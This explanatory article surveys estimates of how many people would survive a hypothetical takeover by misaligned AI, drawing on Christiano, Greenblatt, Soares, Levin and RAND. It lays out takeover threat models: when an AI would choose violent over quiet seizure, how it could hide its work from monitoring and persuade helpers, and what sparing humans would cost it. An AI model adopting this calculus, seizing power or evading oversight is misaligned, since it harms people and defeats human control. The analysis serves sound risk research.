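# Human survival after an AI takeover: how the odds are estimated and what they change

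## What survival after an AI takeover means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against their developers' wishes. AI systems are misaligned when their aims go seriously against what their developers intended. Most researchers on the subject ask how likely a takeover is and how to prevent one. A smaller group of writers, mainly in essays and long comment threads since 2023, asks how many people would die after a takeover and whether anyone would survive.

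Whether an AI takes over is a separate question from whether humans survive. A system that held all power could kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect of other projects. It could also have some reason, perhaps a slight one, to leave people alive. Writers who regard takeover as a serious danger disagree widely about which to expect.

### Two questions, two numbers

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, published guesses for both the chance of an AI takeover and the chance that most people die. He put the chance of a takeover at 22%, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter systems that the first ones build. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI able to make human labour obsolete, at 20%. He gave a 46% chance that humanity somehow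 spoils its future irreversibly in the same ten years.

Christiano's 20% chance that most people die combines 11 points for deaths because of a takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or in the rapid change shortly after. He puts takeover at 22%, so most people die in only half of his takeovers. His 46% chance of a ruined future is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death without one, and 15 for other kinds of ruin, such as a permanent dystopia or a civilisation that drives itself crazy. Mass death accounts for 20 of those 46 points, so most people survive in more than half of his ruined futures.

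Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, warning that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The numbers are also three years old. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and added that most people could die. The way he split up the old figures still holds, even though their sizes are out of date.

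The "half" of takeovers that kill most people is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened. Imagine 100 futures that match Christiano's figures. Takeover happens in 22 of them, and in 11 of those 22 it kills most people. Given a takeover, then, the chance that it kills most people is 11 out of 22. Without the "given", it is 11 out of 100. In symbols, with T for the takeover and D for mass death because of it:

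P(D | T) = P(D and T) / P(T) = 0.11 / 0.22 = 0.5

Survival estimates usually assume that an AI takeover has happened, and this condition is easy to overlook. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in September 2025, estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over, with about half of all living people dying on average. Its closing lines at first left out the words "conditional on AI takeover". Greenblatt added them after one reader had to go back through the post to check.

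Compare Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. He puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. That figure has no condition attached. It looks milder than Greenblatt's 25%, but suppose that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction and that AI causes extinction in no other way. A 10% chance of extinction then requires a 40% chance of takeover within ten years. (Hubinger may of course reject either supposition.)

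### What the terms cover

Greenblatt defines takeover fairly narrowly. Misaligned AI systems that no human group controls must seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisations. He excludes cases where the systems obtained that power by trading with people and largely kept their side of the deals, and cases where digital successors of humanity, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of it. Christiano's definition is wider. It covers any world governed by AI systems in which people did not manage to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them, even if the systems never seized power. It also applies regardless of how many systems are involved. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no power over their fate even though no single human rules the world.

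AI systems could also gain power slowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a route in which authority passes to AI systems and human agency erodes, possibly through growing dependence and without a single decisive event. A slow transfer would probably kill fewer people than a seizure of power. So a survival estimate that includes every way AI systems could end up in charge covers a different set of scenarios from one that includes only seizures, even if both estimates are 50%.

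Extinction means that no humans remain alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that extinction needs a separate argument, because a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Populations live far apart and in different circumstances, and some may adapt. A case for extinction has to explain why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Careful writers still confuse catastrophe with extinction. When Christiano added up his 46%, he relabelled the 9 percentage points for "most humans die" as extinction. When a reader asked about this, he conceded that he had been imprecise.

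Disempowerment means that people live on but have permanently lost control over the future, though the term is also used more loosely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that it could often fall well short of an existential catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses "takeover catastrophe" to cover both human extinction and two outcomes that some people could survive: humanity loses control over its future, or people lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives.

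Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which can happen with or without extinction. His argument has six premises, none of which requires anyone to die. The fifth is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all humans, and the sixth is that this is an existential catastrophe. He keeps the sixth separate because a person could reject it. Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future of their own will think that humanity's loss of power is less bad for the world.

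If "potential" means the best future still open to humanity, then a takeover that leaves people alive also leaves a splendid future open, because the AI systems could still give them one. Measuring the expected value of the future instead avoids this result, but Carlsmith notes that a discovery that the universe is smaller than people thought could then count as an existential catastrophe. Neither he nor Ord settles the matter. In practice, most writers count a permanent and unwanted loss of control as an existential catastrophe.

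Expected fatalities are the average share of living people who die, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A takeover with an even chance of killing everyone or no one has expected fatalities of 50%. So does a takeover that is certain to kill exactly half of humanity, but its chance of extinction is zero rather than one half. An estimate should therefore include both expected fatalities and the chance of extinction. Christiano told a reader that his probability that more than half of humanity would die was fairly close to the average share he expected to die, which makes sense if nearly everyone or almost no one dies in most outcomes.

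### The range of outcomes

Between a population that carries on and a dead planet lie several outcomes that fit the word "alive" more or less well.

In the best survival scenarios, the AI systems take the rest of the universe and leave the Earth habitable. People live freely from day to day, perhaps under surveillance, but have no say in anything larger. Some writers imagine that humanity would get a solar system or two. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a bleaker version in the comments on his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), in which humanity is confined to the solar system with a low level of technology forever.

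People might also survive in confinement. In one scenario, the AI systems move people into shelters before spreading their industry over the planet, boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere. Greenblatt warns that AI systems with only a very slight wish to keep people alive might do no more than this. People might instead live in a zoo, whose keepers want them around for reasons of their own. The keepers could be the AI systems or an alien civilisation that they meet. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes pictured "a pretty nice zoo" that its owners have also optimised for other things.

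An upload is a mind that runs as software made from a scan of a brain. A willing upload is someone who agreed to the scan, but willingness is hard to judge when an AI has set the terms. The same participant imagined people forced to choose between death, a bare existence in the physical world, and life as an upload with perhaps a thousand times the standard of living. Most might choose the upload, but he still thought their consent would be ambiguous at best.

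In archival survival, people persist only as preserved bodies, brain scans or other records from which someone might revive them. They experience nothing in storage. They will be revived only if someone later has a motive to do it, and opinions differ on whether the revived mind would be the same person.

A more remote kind of survival is re-creation, in which the AI or another civilisation runs a simulation, long after everyone has died, that contains the dead or people very like them. Soares lists "rescue simulations" and restoration by aliens among the exotic afterlives he finds at least plausible. Greenblatt excludes simulated humans who do not really descend from people now living. His estimates also apply to base reality, the physical world that is not itself a simulation. If our world is a simulation, they describe what would happen inside it, assuming it continued faithfully.

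Last comes total death, with no people, no records and no one who brings them back.

The list is ordered from more ordinary kinds of survival to less ordinary ones, not by welfare. A running upload that is treated cruelly would be worse off than a dead person, and Greenblatt notes that people who do not die could still face outcomes as bad as death or worse. One takeover could also produce several of these outcomes. A war might kill most of humanity before the AI systems put the remainder in shelters, and "spared" would poorly describe what those survivors went through.

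### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt's definition of death covers ordinary killing as well as changes made to a person without their informed consent, if they would consider the changes about as bad as death or if the changes turn them into someone extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they strongly approve of it. Uploading someone without consent also counts as death if they would not be fine with it on reflection. People who are willingly uploaded count as alive, and so do those who come to accept the upload on reflection, though he calls this last case messy. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he agreed that a paused upload counts as dead if no one ever unpauses it. He thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because running some uploads would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that any motive to do so should be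 enough.

Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He does not count it as extinction if people make an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. If the AI systems let everyone now alive reach a natural old age but prevented any more births, his 2025 definition would count that as extinction, because everyone would be dead within 300 years. Yet in 2023, in the thread under Soares's essay, he said that he would not describe people in roughly that position as killed.

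Soares counts far more outcomes as death. He wrote that every plausible continuation of humanity he could see passes through something he counts "pretty squarely" as death. If an AI burns everyone's bodies and aliens later restore their minds, he calls that death followed by an afterlife. He also denies that an AI would spare anyone just because it was slightly fond of "something kinda like humans". He argues that people trying to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and that an AI preserving humanity in a similar way would end up with a facsimile. He accepts that confinement to the solar system would not be death, but he thinks it improbable.

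Three sample outcomes show where the two definitions part.

| Outcome | Greenblatt | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The AI ruins the Earth's surface but keeps people in shelters, with bodies and minds intact | Survival | Survival, though he thinks it improbable |
| The AI scans everyone unasked and destroys the bodies; aliens buy the scans and run them | Survival for those who accept it on reflection, death for the rest | Death, with an afterlife |
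| The AI rewires every brain so that people adore it; their bodies are unharmed | Death | Death, since what remains is a facsimile |

As an illustration, assume that a takeover is equally likely to end in each of these three ways, and that everyone in the second case comes to accept it. For the same AI behaviour, the chance of extinction is then one in three under Greenblatt's definition and two in three under Soares's. It is also one in three if survival means only that human bodies are alive, but then the second outcome counts as extinction, whereas under Greenblatt's definition the third does.

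How much this matters for real estimates is less clear. Greenblatt said in the discussion that counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths would not change his numbers much, because keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources and he expects most of the effort to go into what people actually want. He also raised his estimate of the chance of mass death from the spread of AI industry from about 25% to perhaps 35%, and attributed much of his change in views to doubt about what counts as extinction. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless his doubt concerned some other borderline case.

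Both definitions have drawbacks. Greenblatt's makes death depend on opinion, so the same procedure kills a person who objects to it but not a neighbour who doesn't mind. A reader pointed out that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. On this definition, nobody could count the dead without knowing what billions of people would think after reflection. Soares defends his usage by appealing to ordinary speech, noting that most people profess belief in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers. That usage is fair for a warning, but it makes an estimate less informative because it doesn't distinguish a restored mind that lives happily for a million years from a permanent death. It is better to give odds for each outcome and let readers apply their own idea of death.

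### The people and the steps

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the most pessimistic in this debate. Christiano and Greenblatt think a good part of humanity could well survive a takeover, though both still regard one as a disaster. Carlsmith mostly contributes a method, which is to break a forecast into premises and give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He warns that this method can mislead, because people hesitate to give any single premise a high probability and struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are really true.

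An estimate of survival has the same form. It starts by assuming a takeover and then works through these steps:

1. Judge how many people die in the takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way.
2. Work out what it would cost the AI systems to leave the rest alive during the industrial expansion, the rapid build-up of factories, energy and machines that could make the Earth uninhabitable.
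3. Ask whether the systems would care enough to pay that cost, and whether any of them would positively want to harm people.
4. Ask whether anyone else would pay them to spare people. The candidates are aliens they might meet, whoever might be simulating them, and civilisations they can never contact. An exchange of the last kind goes by the name of acausal trade: each side acts on its model of what the other would do.
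5. Combine the answers without counting the same death twice.
6. Compare the result with surveys and with estimates that people reached by other methods.

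## How many people die in the takeover itself

The struggle for power in a takeover may kill people before the winner decides what to do with the survivors. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks it could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. The number of deaths depends heavily on whether killing people would help the AI systems win.

### What raises and lowers the toll

An AI that cannot win safely without violence has a reason to kill large numbers of people, because doing so might raise its chance of success. The danger may continue after the struggle if the AI has most of the power but not all of it. People would then still be at least a slight threat, and Greenblatt thinks that exterminating most of them might improve the AI's odds of keeping its power.

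Greenblatt counts deaths from failed takeover attempts as well as successful ones. One AI might kill millions and lose, and a different AI might succeed a year later, in which case he includes the deaths from both. He also thinks that having more rogue systems makes it more likely that at least one of them would benefit from mass death. A reader of his notes added that rivalry gives each system a reason to hurry. Another system with different aims might strike first, so a risky plan now looks better than a safe plan later.

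The same reader expected a far higher toll than Greenblatt because nuclear arsenals already exist and a nuclear war would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt replied that human coups typically kill only a small share of a country's people. He guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill under a quarter of humanity, with fewer than a billion direct deaths. The reader conceded that his information on nuclear winter was probably out of date. The comparison with coups is only partly reassuring, because people who stage a coup want a country with workers and taxpayers, and an AI with enough robots might not.

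A large lead in capability lowers the death toll, because the AI could disarm everyone who might oppose it or leave them no way to resist. Sparing people could also help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period, as Greenblatt suggests. An AI that still needs people to run power stations and repair data centres would damage itself by killing them.

### Why a weaker AI may kill more people

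Greenblatt expects a higher share of people to die if the AI systems are less powerful, because they would find it harder to make victory nearly certain without killing. A small model shows how this works. Suppose an AI can choose between a quiet plan, which succeeds with probability q, and a violent plan, which succeeds with probability v but kills most people. It values winning at 1 and values having people alive afterwards at an extra k. Leaving aside what it gets if it loses, the quiet plan is worth q(1 + k) and the violent plan is worth v. The AI therefore prefers the quiet plan only when

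k > v/q − 1

A weak AI might have a 40% chance of success with a quiet plan and a 60% chance with a violent one. It would choose the quiet plan only if it valued human survival more than half as much as victory (k above 0.5). A much stronger AI might have a 99.0% chance with the quiet plan and a 99.1% chance with the violent one, so it would choose the quiet plan if k were above about 0.001.

These invented numbers also show why a very slight wish to keep people alive does little good during the takeover. Greenblatt counts anything above a thousandth as a large motivation. A motivation of one billionth might protect people from the AI's industry later, but would restrain neither AI in the example. The strong AI spares people only if it cares a good deal about them or if violence gains it nothing. If its lead is big enough, violence may well gain it nothing and could deprive it of allies and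 working factories.

The pattern holds only down to a point, because a very weak AI can neither win nor kill on a large scale. The death toll is probably highest with an AI of intermediate strength, which can do enormous damage but can't be sure of winning without it. The kind of weakness also matters, because an AI that needs human labour has a reason to keep people alive, while one that fears losing to human armies has a reason to kill them.

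Greenblatt concludes from this step that measures which fail to prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce how many people die on the way to it.

### Greenblatt's figures

Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Both figures assume that a takeover happens and that the industrial expansion afterwards does not cause extinction. The second assumption is odd because it concerns a later event, but it lets him add the figures for this step to those for the next without counting the same extinction twice.

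Extinction supplies 5 of the 25 percentage points. The other 20 come from the 95% of cases in which somebody survives. If s is the average share of people who die in those cases, then

0.25 = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × s, so s ≈ 0.21

With 8.3 billion people alive, that is an average of roughly 1.7 billion deaths across takeovers that humanity survives. Greenblatt does not say whether the share killed would be similar each time or range from almost nobody to almost everybody. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

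### Levin's case for two peaks

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin says he expects either relatively few deaths or the death of nearly everyone. He gives only an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, measured across all futures, including those with no takeover.

Greenblatt thinks an AI could kill billions of people as a side effect of its industry while the rest survive. Levin's first reason for finding this unlikely is that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately. They would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. For Greenblatt's scenario to happen, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards.

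Once we assume a takeover, one half of that choice no longer applies, because if people defeat the AI, it has not taken over unless a later attempt succeeds. Most of Levin's peak at low death tolls therefore seems to come from futures in which AI never takes over, and given a takeover he expects far more deaths than Greenblatt does.

People who are losing a war can also surrender. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, gives the example of the Netherlands in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The country of 9 million gave up in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. But surrender makes sense only if people expect to live under the victor, and nobody would surrender to an AI that was visibly about to boil the oceans. The German occupiers also went on to murder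 more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, so far more people died under the occupation than in the attack that secured it.

Levin next argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low, but once they are overwhelmed and drug factories shut down, deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and massacres may follow. Levin expects armies, hospitals, electric grids and supply chains to fail together in the same sudden way against a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. This is a good reason to expect a jump in deaths, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to die, since a tenfold rise from 0.5% would take the death toll to only 5%.

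Levin imagines AI systems with every combination of capability and intention, and argues that only a small fraction of them would kill around half of humanity. Many would be constrained or friendly enough to kill few people, and many would kill everybody. He compares this with airliner accidents. The overwhelming majority kill no one, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers.

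Everyone aboard an airliner is in the same crash, but humanity is spread over many places with different defences, so a fleet is a better comparison than a single aircraft. Suppose 100 aircraft carry equal numbers of passengers, and each has an even chance of losing everyone or no one. If one event decides the fate of all 100, either no passengers die or all of them do. If the aircraft's fates are independent, there is about a 95% chance that between 40% and 60% of the passengers die. Levin's two peaks therefore depend on humanity sharing one fate, and his argument about failing defences supports that better than his airliner analogy does. A single AI with worldwide reach might well give everyone the same fate, but several rival AI systems, or an AI that attacks only the countries able to stop it, might not.

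Air crashes are also unintended. An accident is unlikely to produce a death toll within a narrow range, but an AI might choose to kill as many people as it needs to and then stop. Levin points out that within decades of Hiroshima, states could have destroyed city centres tens of thousands of times over, and he expects a superintelligence to have a similar excess of killing power. But states have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so his example shows only that they had the ability. If Greenblatt's guess about the toll of a large nuclear exchange is right, it would also fall well within the range that Levin considers very unlikely.

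Levin's remaining argument is that a rogue AI may not be rational. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona, and that a future system might kill everyone even at great harm and risk to itself. This is a fair objection to any estimate that assumes the AI carefully weighs gains against losses. But a badly confused system is less likely to succeed in taking over, so the objection is strongest for an AI that becomes unstable after it has won.

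Past wars offer some evidence on the shape of the distribution. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical curves to historical conflict deaths and finds that years in which war killed more than about 0.1% of humanity become rare very quickly. Curves fitted to the deadliest years make extinction by war astronomically unlikely. However, the estimates vary greatly with the type of curve, and their 95th percentile is 5.02%, which the paper treats as far too high. The historical data therefore have Levin's peak at low tolls but no sign of the one near 100%. The missing peak is only weak evidence against him, because no past war had a side that could do entirely without human beings. The review *Extinction of the human species* argues more generally that extinction would take events that were either historically very improbable or unprecedented.

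Greenblatt and Levin could both be partly right, because an average of 25% is compatible with two peaks. But Greenblatt's 5% estimate for extinction at this step is too low for a large peak at total death. Levin's upper peak covers slightly more than extinction, since it includes cases where the AI keeps a tiny remnant of humanity in something like a zoo.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

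Many warnings about AI leave out how everyone would die. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from September 2026, Nate Soares says he means "literally everyone on the planet dying" and thinks this is the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that an AI could do the delicate physical work of making a biological weapon.

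*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American think tank RAND, tried to test whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working through three means that an AI might use. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not a catastrophe or a collapse of society.

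The conclusions differ by method, as Vermeer's article and the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* show.

| Means | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to reach extinction | People are too dispersed, and some farmland would remain usable |
| Engineered disease | Extinction is possible, and its likelihood is unknown | Some communities would isolate themselves |
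| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, but the part AI would play is unclear | The work would have to escape international monitoring |

The last survivors would be the hardest to kill. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. If that means 5,000, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in 1.7 million. The team thought that a capable attacker might realistically use several methods together. A disease would not need to be so lethal if the attacker had another way to kill the survivors.

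From these scenarios the team drew up four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail, but that developers could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

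The list shows that the team had in mind an AI that starts out in a world people still run, where they can discover its plans and its electricity depends on their labour. An AI that has completed a takeover already controls the important physical systems and no longer has to hide from anyone able to stop it. It may also have machines that can replace human workers, though a takeover doesn't guarantee this. The objective is then the main one of the four requirements still in doubt. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that a struggle for power would probably leave survivors, which fits Greenblatt's 5%, but much weaker evidence about what an AI could do to those survivors once its control was secure.

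The Existential Risk Observatory makes much the same objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. An AI would need to kill far fewer people to gain control than to cause extinction, and once in control it could take its time killing the rest. The group also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only the three methods the team studied. One reader replied that even a rogue AI has limited tools, and that the group should have offered a concrete strategy of its own. The request is reasonable, but the point about control holds whatever tools the AI uses.

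Vermeer says his team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, so the study gives no probability that an AI would have that objective. The team also concluded that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone was deliberately seeking it. In the climate scenario, part of the reason is that the effort would have to be hidden from human observers. After a takeover, there may be no observers able to stop it, and an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable through its industry without wanting anyone dead.

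### Mistakes in counting the dead

A takeover could kill billions of people without causing human extinction. If it killed 8 billion of today's 8.3 billion people, it would be the worst disaster in history, but 300 million people would survive.

Survivors of the takeover would not necessarily be safe. RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, warns that a small population in a collapsed society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from two other outcomes. In one, civilisation collapses irreversibly, and people may remain alive but unable to rebuild a viable future. In the other, living people can no longer reproduce, and concluding that this leads to extinction requires further biological and technological assumptions.

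Readers have also overstated what RAND's study shows. L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Vermeer and his colleagues could not rule out extinction but "thought they probably should". Vermeer's own article, however, ends by saying it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. The column also claims that all three threats require human action, but the report says that "an actor" would have to seek extinction, and in the study's scenarios that actor can be an AI. In the column, Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they rest on untestable assumptions. That criticism applies equally to Greenblatt's 5% and Soares's near certainty, and it is not evidence that the true figure is low.

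Finally, deaths from the misuse of AI do not count toward the toll of a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A pandemic that terrorists started with an AI's help would fall under the 9 percentage points that Christiano assigns to mass death from other causes.

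## What it costs an AI to leave people alive

An AI that has secured its power could still kill the survivors without ill will. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* explains why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would destroy them. Real AI systems might care slightly, and Soares later added a note saying that he was addressing only the case of complete indifference. But his explanation also shows what an AI would give up by sparing people.

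### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Living things contain energy that an AI could use to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Soares recalls, from an old calculation that he hasn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

The Sun offers far more energy than the biosphere. If Soares's tenfold figure is right, burning the whole biosphere would give an AI about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a millisecond. An AI that wanted most of the Sun's output might surround it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would then freeze. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2 billion.

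Soares argues that an AI can take the Sun, the asteroids and the biosphere, rather than having to choose among them. Even though the Earth offers it little, he says, an indifferent AI will take the biosphere as long as it yields more energy than collecting it uses.

In a comment on the essay, Christiano says he thinks pollution is more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere is. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate as a side effect. Greenblatt adds that the AI might take the planet apart or kill people who got slightly in the way.

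Soares also thinks survivors would be a threat, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could challenge the first. He expects an AI to find killing everyone easier than watching them all for signs of a new project. One reader replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. A human body uses about 100 watts. Even if each person's guards used a hundred times as much, guarding 8.3 billion people would take about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output.

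Soares also doesn't expect people to survive by being useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and most of those that remain are kept because people like them. An AI that could rearrange human atoms into a better trading partner would do so.

This argument works for an AI that is completely indifferent to human lives, because any gain would outweigh them, even half a millisecond of sunlight. But if the AI cares even slightly, its choice depends on how much it would have to give up to keep people alive.

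### The price of a month

Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mainly by saving time. He thinks keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year, and says that people who share Soares's view of how fast AI will develop should expect only hours or days. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, puts the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that the AI systems would give up "well less than one billionth" of what they could eventually reach.

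Neither of them gives a calculation, but Ord's paper makes one possible. Delay has a cost because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies away until even light sent from here could never catch them. The region still within reach, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. Every year its radius shrinks by about one light year, on a scale that allows for the expansion of space. Since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the share of volume lost is about three times the share of radius lost:

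3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion per year, or about three galaxies. The cost of one month is a twelfth of that:

1 / 5 billion × 1 / 12 = 1 / 60 billion

An AI that delays by a month loses about a quarter of a galaxy. This is within Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of two days to five years. It also supports Greenblatt's claim, since the loss is 60 times smaller than a billionth for a month's delay and five times smaller for a year's.

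| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | less than a hundredth |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | a quarter |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 300 |

The last row matters because nobody knows how long the delay would be. Even if Christiano and Greenblatt's estimates are a hundred times too low, the AI would still give up only a tiny share of the resources available to it.

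The shares hardly depend on how fast the AI's probes travel. Ord finds nearly the same proportional losses at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. The shares also don't depend on how many galaxies a civilisation could colonise. That number is less certain, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts it at about 4 billion, a fifth of Ord's figure. The shares do depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that his limits may not hold if the expansion of space stops accelerating.

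Ord says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. A patient AI might therefore want to pause to perfect its probes anyway, in which case it would lose nothing extra by that pause.

The same reasoning can also count against sparing people. If leaving them alive raised the AI's chance of losing everything by more than one in 60 billion, the AI would expect to lose more from that risk than from a month's delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans far below one in a billion. That chance is low enough to ignore if the AI would lose little from the inconvenience. But a one-in-a-billion chance of total defeat would be 60 times as bad for the AI as the month's delay, so the danger from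 people may be a stronger reason against sparing them than the delay is.

Competition from aliens could raise the price too. Ord notes that the frontier between two expanding civilisations depends on when each one starts, but he puts no number on the cost of starting late. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that aliens in every direction set out at the same time as the AI and travel equally fast, close to the speed of light, so that the AI meets them halfway. If it starts a year late, each frontier moves half a light year towards it. With frontiers a billion light years away, the share of its territory that it loses is

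3 × 0.5 / 1 billion = 1.5 / 1 billion

per year, or about one part in 8 billion per month. That is between seven and eight times the loss without aliens. For a single month to cost a full billionth, the frontiers would have to be only about 125 million light years away.

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) instead treats one planet, the Earth, as what the AI gives up by sparing humanity. Ord's figures imply that a quarter of a galaxy contains at least 10 billion stars, so the AI would lose vastly more from the delay than from giving up the planet. Anyone who hoped to compensate an AI for sparing people would have to make up for the delay as well.

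All these losses are small as shares of the total but large in absolute terms. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, and a reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that this is "a lotta galaxies" to give up for one planet. Whether an AI would care more about the share or the number of galaxies depends on its motives, which we can't infer from the size of the loss.

### The Earth, shelters or uploads

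Greenblatt thinks an AI would need the most resources to keep people alive by preserving the Earth, fewer to move them into shelters, and the fewest to keep them only as uploads.

To preserve the Earth, an AI would have to limit its industry here and do more of its growing in space. One reader expected this to be a serious handicap, because starting on the Moon and then moving to Mercury would cause delays that are hard to avoid. In the discussion of his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimated the delay at less than three years and probably less than one. By Ord's figures, the AI would lose about 0.2 billionths of the reachable universe with a one-year delay and about 0.6 billionths with a three-year delay.

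Shelters would let the AI use the Earth more freely. It could expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build them, slow down where necessary while it moved people in, and then resume work that ruins the surface. Only the slowdown counts as a delay. Greenblatt thinks it would probably last less than a month, at least if AI industry grows quickly. That may be optimistic, because the AI would have to move about 280 million people a day to shelter everyone in a month, including those who hid or refused to go. But even a ten-year delay would lose the AI only about 2 billionths of what it could otherwise gain.

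Greenblatt's notes suggest that uploading people would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or even less. An AI would lose that much from a delay of less than two days, very little time to find and scan 8.3 billion people, although much of the scanning could go on while the factories grew. In the later discussion, he said that the delays for uploads and shelters seem comparable. If so, uploading people instead of sheltering them saves far less than his notes imply.

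One reader was surprised for the opposite reason, thinking that keeping people alive must take far more than a thousand times the resources of storing them, since shelters have to support the living for generations. Greenblatt answered that upkeep hardly matters in the long run, because a patient AI could give humanity an entire star after a few decades and lose far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. Ord's estimate that 10²¹ to 10²³ stars are within reach supports this.

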